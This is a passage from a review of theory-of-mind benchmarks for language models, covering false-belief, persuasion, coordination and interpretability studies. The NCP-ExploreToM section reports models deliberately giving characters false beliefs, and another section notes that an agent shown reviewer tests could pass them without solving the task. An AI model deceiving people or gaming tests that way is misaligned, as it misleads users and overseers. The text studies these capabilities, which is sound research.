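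Deletion also can't help when a character has to know a secret and keep it. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed three to five agents in workplace scenarios with both public and private messages. A program controlled which messages each agent received, but the agents had to decide what to tell whom. In one scenario, a personnel officer has to help plan layoffs without revealing who is on protected leave. GPT-5 did best, with 62% on a score that combines sharing the right facts, asking the right people, working quickly and protecting secrets.

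Asking a model what a character knows also tests something different from having it speak as that character. Zhang's models could say that Mira had not heard Alex and then have her repeat his words. The SimpleToM benchmark examines this gap between knowing and doing with short stories. FANToM could test both with a small addition. After the usual questions about what Kailey knows, the model would write her reply to someone asking what kind of dog Linda has. It would then do the same for a second version of the conversation, changing only the dog's breed from retriever to poodle. If Kailey said "retriever" in the first version and "poodle" in the second, the model would be using information she had missed, even if it had answered every question about her knowledge correctly.

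## Tests of whether models act on the mental states they infer

In a supermarket, Mary picks up a closed can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. A reader can tell that she doesn't know about the mould because she can't see into the can. Saying what someone's mental state is, as the reader does here, is called attribution. Predicting that Mary will therefore pay for the chips is application, which means using a mental state to predict, judge or choose an action. ToMATO and FANToM test only attribution. A model can do well on these tests and still ignore the mental state when it matters, as Zhang's role-playing models did.

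### One story and three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models with three questions about each of 1,147 stories like Mary's:

- **Awareness:** is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each story has two sentences. The first gives a fact, and in the second someone acts without knowing it. The stories cover ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws and locked phones. They leave out words like "see" and "notice", so a model has to use common sense to work out what the character knows. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three annotators accepted on every point.

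They tested 21 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Guessing gives 50% on every question.

| Model | Released | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

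Almost every strong model correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould, but many then answered as if she knew about it. GPT-4o labelled actions like hers unreasonable about five times out of six. A child makes a similar mistake when they say that Sally will look in the box. When people answered the same questions about 50 of the stories, their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

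GPT-5, the newest model in the study, did worse at application than o1-preview, which is almost a year older. Nobody seems to have published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have this problem.

### Reminding a model of its own answer

In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer and explained that the neighbour could be bitten while helping to carry the toolbox. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

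Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own inferences by putting the awareness question and the model's answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. The reminder adds no new fact about the story, so these models could usually predict what an unaware person would do once the prompt brought up awareness. Judgment scores also rose but stayed lower, reaching 84.1% for Claude and only 42.2% for GPT-4o. An instruction to think about what each person is aware of worked better for GPT-4o, raising its judgment score to 86.7%.

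The most recent results are for small models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of behaviour questions. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding a brief round of training on an answered example before each question raised it to 69.7%.

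They contrast two explanations: the model may lack some of the reasoning it needs, or it may have the knowledge but fail to use it. The improvement shows that an ordinary test understates what the model can do. It doesn't prove that the model already had everything it needed, because the answered examples may have taught it something. Not every kind of help improved both skills. Showing Llama an answered example in the prompt raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

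The size of the gap also depends on the test. Gu and colleagues had measured 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment for a version of the same Llama model. The two sets of results may differ because Gu and colleagues had the model write an answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options. On OpenToM, the difference between the two kinds of question was at most 8.5 points for any of their three models, compared with 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM.

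### Giving other characters true and false beliefs

A model that predicts what Mary will do is still answering questions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models change what characters believe. In their test, NCP-ExploreToM, the model gets a list of goals and has to achieve them by moving people and objects around a building. The model cannot talk to anyone, and the characters go wherever it sends them.

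In one example, the goals are that Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is in reception, and Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model can move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception. It takes Anne's role in the Sally-Anne test and must give Olivia a false belief. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve second-order beliefs.

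Of the 600 tasks, 440 require at least one false belief. Slater and colleagues also made a question version of each task, with a story in which the goals come true and questions about where everything is and who believes what. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts and variances.

| | Acting: true beliefs only | Acting: false beliefs | Questions: false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
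| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat people at creating false beliefs, although its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. The human score comes from 40 online workers who had passed two practice tasks. One worker attempted each test task. The workers used a drag-and-drop display because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text. They were new to the game, so practised players might well do better.

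Among the four strongest models, question scores were a poor predictor of acting scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but created the fewest false beliefs, while GPT-5 scored lowest on the questions and was by far the best at acting. The relationship was also weak within GPT-5's results. It achieved 82% of the false-belief goals whose questions it got right and 73% of those whose questions it got wrong. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple plan when it acts, whereas the questions are about a story that may be harder to follow.

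#### Is the difference between true and false beliefs reassuring?

Every model did better when the goals involved only true beliefs. Slater and colleagues find this mildly reassuring because it suggests that models are better at informing others than at deceiving them.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, achieved 88% of the true-belief goals, about as many as people, but only one of the 440 false-belief goals. This gap seems to reflect how hard the tasks are, and is weak evidence of whether a model would be willing to deceive anyone. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model can often create a true belief just by moving things while the others watch. To create a false belief, it has to work out who must leave, and when. The gap between true-belief and false-belief goals is also much smaller for GPT-5, at eight points, than for people, at 35.

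### Sharing information and asking for it

SOTOPIA-TOM, the workplace test in which a personnel officer must not reveal who is on protected leave, requires agents to talk to each other. YS and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in eight sectors, including healthcare and defence. Each agent begins with some private facts, rules about sharing them, and a guide to what each colleague is likely to know. GPT-5.2 judges the conversation on four points, and the overall score is a geometric mean, so one low score reduces it sharply.

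GPT-5's best overall score, 62%, combines very uneven results. It scored 0.99 out of 1 for obtaining needed facts quickly and 0.78 for sharing the right facts, but only 0.29 for asking the right people. None of the six models scored above 0.32 on that last measure. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked, and in most of the others it asked the wrong person or used the wrong channel.

YS and colleagues conclude that models are poor at seeking information, which may be too harsh on GPT-5. The asking score counts only deliberate requests, so an agent gets no credit for a fact that a colleague volunteers. GPT-5's agents usually received what they needed almost at once, so they had no reason to ask for it. A fairer score would count only the facts that nobody had offered.

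#### Writing instructions for other agents

Some AI systems divide a job between several agents, with one model writing the instructions for the rest. That model has to consider what each agent needs and what it should not see. For example, if the instructions for a programming agent include the private tests meant for its reviewer, that agent can write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

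*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and seven to 13 pieces of information. One piece is a decoy, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model as it writes but is useless to the agents in those roles. The model does each scenario twice, once listing which pieces each role needs and once writing the actual instructions. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

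| Model | Listing what each role needs | Writing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5 | 2.3 |

The 33 models averaged 17.2% across both formats. When listing, they gave a role something it should not have about 2.2 times per scenario on average, compared with 0.5 for GPT-5.5.

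Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 did worse at writing, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. If models generally knew what each role needed and failed to act on it, they should all have done worse. The two formats are also scored differently. A program checks the written instructions for distinctive phrases from each piece, so it can miss a small leak or count a good paraphrase as an omission. But it agreed with human markers in 712 of 716 cases, so such errors probably explain only a little of the difference.

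As with FANToM's "All" score, strict marking makes the models look worse than they are. When listing, GPT-5.5 gave the roles 96% of the pieces they needed but failed almost half the scenarios. The answer key is also debatable in places. In one scenario, four agents must report any difficulties to a dispatcher, and the key gives the reporting instruction only to those four. A careful manager might also give it to the dispatcher, so that the dispatcher knows what to expect. The paper's five authors checked the key themselves and report no human scores.

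PerspectiveGap may have little to do with theory of mind in the usual sense. The roles come with job descriptions, and a model can work out most of the answers from those without considering what anyone believes.

### Poor inference, or something else?

A model can correctly infer the other person's mental states and still fail these tests because it plans badly, misreads its instructions or follows a norm that conflicts with the answer key.

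#### Planning

The clearest attempt to separate inference from planning is a persuasion game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A persuader tries to get a simple bot to choose the persuader's favourite of three policy proposals. The bot has preferences about outcomes but lacks some facts about the proposals. Telling it two particular facts makes it choose the persuader's favourite, but telling it everything makes it choose a different proposal. The persuader can see the bot's preferences and what information it has in one condition, and has to ask about them in the other.

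OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, succeeded 65% of the time when it could see this information and 6% when it could not. The researchers put chance at about 10%. People succeeded 22% of the time with the information and 29% without it. So o3 could use the bot's mental states when it was shown them, but failed when they were hidden.

This doesn't show that o3 is bad at inferring mental states, because the bot answers truthfully whenever someone asks. When the information was hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 seems to have started disclosing facts before it had learned enough. Moore and colleagues accept that the result could also be due to weak planning, weak working memory or the fact that the bot never volunteers anything. It could help to add a third condition in which the bot opens the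 chat by stating what it knows and wants. If o3 did well in that condition, its main problem would be failing to ask.

Successful persuasion is also ambiguous evidence that a model acts on the mental states it infers. When people played the target instead of the bot, o3 did better than human persuaders overall, but Moore and colleagues suggest that it relied on rhetoric, which works on people but not on the bot.

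SOTOPIA-TOM also controls for planning. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.15 to 0.40 when it kept notes on what the other agents knew and wanted, and to 0.33 when it instead kept equally long notes on its own plans. Roughly 70% of the improvement therefore came from organised note-taking. Notes on the model's own plans led to better questions, whereas notes on other agents reduced serious privacy violations from 7.1% to 2.7%.

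#### Instructions and norms

SimpleToM's judgment question, "Was that reasonable?", can mean reasonable given what Mary knew or a good idea given the facts, and buying mouldy chips is a bad idea. In one explanation, Claude called an action unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue". Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three strong models, which never scored above 30%, so the low scores aren't due to one particular phrase. But a model that calls any action involving mould or snakes unreasonable would fail every version.

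SimpleToM cannot rule this out, because every character in it is unaware of the key fact. The correct answers are always that the person doesn't know, will act normally and behaved reasonably. A model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would get a perfect score on it, and one that always answered "no" to the judgment question would get zero. The remedy is to add true-belief stories, as researchers did for the Sally-Anne task. In a true-belief version of Mary's story, the can would be transparent and she would see the mould before walking to the cashier. A model that uses her mental state should answer differently for the two versions, while a merely cautious one would disapprove of her behaviour in both.

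### What ToMATO leaves unmeasured

Each ToMATO question specifies a character, a line and a type of mental state, so the tested model never has to notice for itself that Ethan's opinion of Liam matters. GPT-4o failed at this kind of noticing with the snake. Even when a question asks what a character will do, the correct answer is a recorded intention, so the question doesn't test whether a model can predict the character's next action.

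The conversation is also over before the tested model reads it. The model can't ask Ethan what is wrong, and its answer has no effect on what he thinks next. A model could therefore score high and still ask too little, reveal a secret or press on after upsetting someone in a conversation of its own.

ToMATO's conversations could be used to test these skills. Researchers could stop Liam and Ethan's conversation when Ethan says he doesn't want to be a burden, give the tested model Liam's goal and have it write Liam's next line. Llama-3-70B would continue to play Ethan, and his next hidden thought would show how he interpreted the line. In half of the runs, the tested model would also see Ethan's latest hidden thought before replying. If that made its replies more successful, it had probably been misreading Ethan. If it made no difference, the harder part was probably deciding what to say to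 him.

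## What benchmark success shows about social cognition in models

Researchers can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the model has a theory of mind, because some use the term for the ability to answer certain questions correctly and others for a particular way of arriving at the answers. ToMATO records only the answers, so what its scores show about social cognition depends partly on which definition a researcher uses.

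### The dispute over emergence

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of training on text. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) summarises the evidence. Kosinski gave 11 models two kinds of false-belief task. One resembled the Sally-Anne task. In the other, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the models could not simply have memorised the answers, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the study. Kosinski also left open the possibility that the classic tasks do not measure theory of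 mind.

Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to the tasks. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman concluded that what is inside these models is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested models on a wider range of tasks, found similar failures, and attributed the successes to shallow shortcuts. They compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

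Later findings made these failures harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered tasks, although models did worse still. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Pi and colleagues explicitly stated what the alterations implied, for example that Sam can see what is in a transparent bag. This corrected many of the models' errors, so the difficulty had often been in working out what Sam could see, rather than in inferring her beliefs from what she saw.

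### Later models on altered tasks

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* uses new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. Claude with reasoning scored highest, with 10 out of 14, followed by GPT-5 with 9.5 and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini with 9 each. One story uses Ullman's best-known alteration, with toys in a see-through shoebox labelled "nike shoes". Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 all got full marks on it, so strong models no longer fail on this alteration.

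Most of the lost points came from two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower as soon as he walks in. Every model answered with the chest, and Claude's reasoning contained a description of the story as a "classic false belief task". The other story involves a transparent bag of water, and only GPT-5 got any credit for it.

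The researchers suggest that these stories require a reader to picture the scene. But the stories also state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect every sentence in a written story to matter. A person could easily take the sentence about what Adu doesn't know as a hint that he still has the wrong belief. The study reports no human answers, so it is unclear how many people would say "suitcase".

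Newer models' reasoning can also draw on published research about false beliefs. In a study from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 predicted people's answers to a version of the violin story used to study the curse of knowledge. It mentioned published findings in 46–62% of its reasoning traces. It predicted that people would estimate an 80–85% chance that the owner would look in the original container, but they estimated 59–71%. The findings it mentioned mostly came from simpler tasks with two containers instead of four.

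### Does GPT-4o have a theory?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that success on tasks like these leaves out what makes theory of mind a theory. They define it as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. If Jason wants an apple and thinks there are apples in the basket, the model predicts that he will go to the basket. It also works in reverse, so that seeing him go there is evidence about what he wants and believes. Such a model need not resemble a human one, but it should have three properties:

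- **Coherence:** it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically.
- **Abstractness:** it applies the same principles in different situations.
- **Consistency:** it uses the same principles to predict actions and to explain them.

#### Coherence: a box and a basket

In the first test, ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Nine combinations of beliefs, three possible desires and nine combinations of actual contents make 243 questions. The actual contents should not affect the answer, since Jason doesn't know them.

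Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it has something he likes and the box has nothing he likes. This is true of four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so "box" is the sensible prediction about 85% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with those of six simple rule-based models. One used beliefs, desires and distance. The others left out at least one of these, and one of them always predicted the box. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with those of the complete model, which suggests that its predictions were coherent.

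#### Abstractness: the same problem at a film festival

MovieWorld has the same structure with a different story. Jason is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the drawback is waiting instead of walking. Every question in one world has a counterpart in the other, so a model that used the same principles in both should give matching answers. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds correlated, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

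| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| His desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs matched well. Muchovej and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had no abstract model of other minds. The correlation for actions is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the correct answers are so lopsided. Let $p$ be the share of questions where the distant option is correct, and suppose a model answers a share $e$ of the questions wrongly in each world, at random. It then chooses the distant option with frequency $q = p + e(1 - 2p)$, and its answers in the two worlds have a correlation of

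$$r = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

With $p = 4/27$ and $e = 0.1$, this is about 0.47. A model that was right 90% of the time in both worlds could therefore get nearly the same correlation as GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the study used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each answer rather than simple choices.

The low correlation for desires may also arise because one action can fit several desires. If Jason opens the nearby box believing that it contains both fruits, he could like apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o then has to rely on what people usually like, and it may reasonably make different assumptions about fruit and films.

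#### Consistency: predictions and explanations

In the last test, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions within each world to calculate what it should infer about Jason's mental states. They then compared this with what it inferred when asked directly.

They also tried a more lenient method. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should also predict that a man who likes oranges and has Jason's beliefs would walk to the basket. GPT-4o can pass this test even if it is wrong about what Jason likes.

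GPT-4o's predictions and inferences fell short of near-perfect agreement by both methods in both worlds. This is the most convincing of the negative results, since the lenient method accepts even a very unusual theory of mind as long as GPT-4o uses it for both. But Muchovej and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are unrelated, because imperfect agreement can still reflect some relationship. They also report no human answers, and people might contradict themselves over hundreds of similar questions too.

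#### What this says about the models of late 2026

The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues limited their conclusion to GPT-4o in a 2025 conference abstract, whereas the abstract of the 2026 paper refers to language models in general. They expect other models to perform similarly because language models struggle to learn causal models from statistical patterns, but they acknowledge that this is an open question.

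Their results show that a model can make sensible predictions in one setting without reliably using the same principles elsewhere, so success on a benchmark is not enough to establish that a newer model has a coherent theory. But the results can't show that newer models lack one. Many current models reason before they answer, which might make their predictions and explanations more consistent, and Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better than people at giving characters false beliefs. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the two worlds on the leading models of late 2026, although it would take only a few hundred short questions per world.

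Some evidence suggests that newer models still perform unevenly across theory-of-mind tests. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two visual tests on nine models that accept images. One test requires taking the perspective of a person who can't see everything the model can. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models answered from their own view in 78% of trials, as children tend to, though reasoning helped several models. The other test requires recognising intentions in the movements of animated triangles, and the models recognised too few. No model was closest to typical adults on both tests. However, the tests also require different visual skills, so uneven results do not prove that a model lacks a single theory of mind.

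### If reliable performance is the ability

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* treats having a skill and acting as if one had it as equivalent, following Alan Turing, who proposed judging machines by their conversation. Ullman's alterations still matter on this view, because a model that fails the altered tasks is not performing reliably. The inconsistency in GPT-4o would matter too, but only because it leads to wrong or contradictory answers.

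A high ToMATO score would mean that a model can infer characters' thoughts from dialogue, provided it did equally well on conversations that other models had generated. If the model scored low, that would mean it can't, except where it lost points on questions with several defensible answers.

### If only the right internal structure counts

Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its forehead. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself. They think theory of mind tests should examine the computation, and they observe that most claims that language models have theory of mind rest on answers alone.

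On this view, both high and low ToMATO scores are weak evidence about whether a model has a theory of mind. A model might score high by knowing how Llama-3-70B tends to write thoughts. A low-scoring model could have a consistent theory that differs from the one implied by the answer key, and Muchovej and colleagues would count that as a theory of mind. Their consistency test can't be run on ToMATO either, because the benchmark never records a character's belief and desire at the same moment.

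#### Looking inside a model

Another approach is to examine the computation directly. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this with three models, including Llama-3-70B, which generated ToMATO. In one story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it being filled.

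Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance, and stores the labels together at the word for the drink. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the label "second drink", and then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each of these two steps a lookback.

To test this, they copied internal activity from the model's run on a second story into its run on the original. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, so the answer is the first drink. If the copied activity contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea" to the original story. If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. Copying from the middle layers (34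 to 52) produced "beer", and copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". This is strong evidence that the model first finds the drink's position in the story and only later the word.

Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". When the researchers copied in the model's internal activity from a story where one character could see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

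These results are evidence that the model does more than associate familiar words, at least in these stories. But the stories state who can see whom, and the experiments used only questions that the model had answered correctly. The mechanism also may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, one of Prakash and colleagues' three models. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for false beliefs and for outdated photographs, which contain no beliefs. Their study leaves open whether the model also has components specific to beliefs.

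Neither study explains how a model does well on ToMATO. A model can retrieve "coffee" because the story contains the word, but nothing in Liam and Ethan's conversation states that Liam is annoyed.

### If adapting to a partner matters more

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because nearly all of them test only prediction. They call this literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. People who can predict a partner usually use the prediction, but the SimpleToM results already suggest that models may not. The researchers measure adaptation by regret, the reward that a player loses over $T$ rounds by not making the best response:

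$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response. The models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so playing the three moves equally often gives a regret of about 1 per round.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
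|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 |

Llama-2-70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but still played no better than chance. Llama-3-70B lost 0.24 points per round even when the prompt gave it the opponent's next move. The DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason, made poor predictions but played excellently. Its regret rose to 0.91 when the opponent responded to its moves instead of playing fixed ones. All these models are now old, but the results show that a model can be good at predicting an opponent's moves and bad at adapting to them, or the reverse.

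The game provides less evidence about minds, because the simple program only keeps a table of what has happened and what has worked, and nobody would credit it with a theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence, since they care about the ability to adapt rather than the method. On their view, a high ToMATO score shows only that a model can identify what Liam and Ethan are thinking, and is little evidence of how it would treat them. A model with a low score might still adapt well.

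#### Choosing the same word

A game in which success depends on what the other player knows is a better test of social reasoning. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. To succeed, the players must find a Schelling point, an option each picks because they expect the other to pick it. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

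| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It suits both jobs. |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't allow for the tailor's job, so the tailor must allow for the surgeon's. |
| Neither | Bicycle | It is unrelated to either job. |

Both players know who knows what. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the 14 models scored about 20–30%, which is poor but better than the 6% expected from two players choosing at random. Models often confused their own knowledge with their partner's. At other times they tracked both correctly but still chose the wrong word.

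Rocca and colleagues present the work as a pilot, with ten scenarios and no human scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model tested, so other frontier models may not do as well. The expected word is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job. A tailor and a surgeon who both chose "stitches" would win the game, but the researchers would not count that word as the expected result.

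### If tests mean something different for models

Hu and colleagues also warn that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a model. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually kept there. A company can also train a model on the particular examples it failed, which can raise the model's score without changing how it solves such problems.

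A model can also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. For example, it may be able to reason about Sam's beliefs but not know that people can see through transparent plastic. Hu and colleagues recommend control questions to test for these extra demands. In ToMATO, a useful control would ask whom "he" refers to in each option of the question about Liam and Ethan. If a model failed the control, its wrong answer to the main question would be weak evidence about its theory of mind. On this view, neither a high nor a low ToMATO score has a clear meaning without such controls. ToMATO does avoid one problem, since its conversations do not follow a famous experiment that models could recognise.

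#### Scoring all of a model's beliefs about the characters

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that answers a question correctly has also understood the story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but wrongly infer that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. OmniToM therefore has the model list the story's relevant facts and what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It uses 895 stories from *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark of ordinary multiple-choice questions.

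Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at listing beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. Models did better when they received the beliefs and only had to classify them, with a top accuracy of 86.0%. One of the hardest parts was deciding whether information was private, shared by some characters or known to all, which models got right 56–75% of the time. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened. Gemma-3-27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions about the same stories.

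The F1 scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, and its lists scored only 72.9 against lists that people had made for 21 other stories. The models' scores also rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama-3.3-70B replaced GPT-5 as the judge, though the ranking stayed almost the same.

Gemma's results suggest that a model's ToMATO score might not reflect how well it keeps track of what characters believe. But ToMATO's recorded thoughts could not serve as an answer key for a test like OmniToM, because each is only one sentence, and a model that listed more of what a character believed would lose points.
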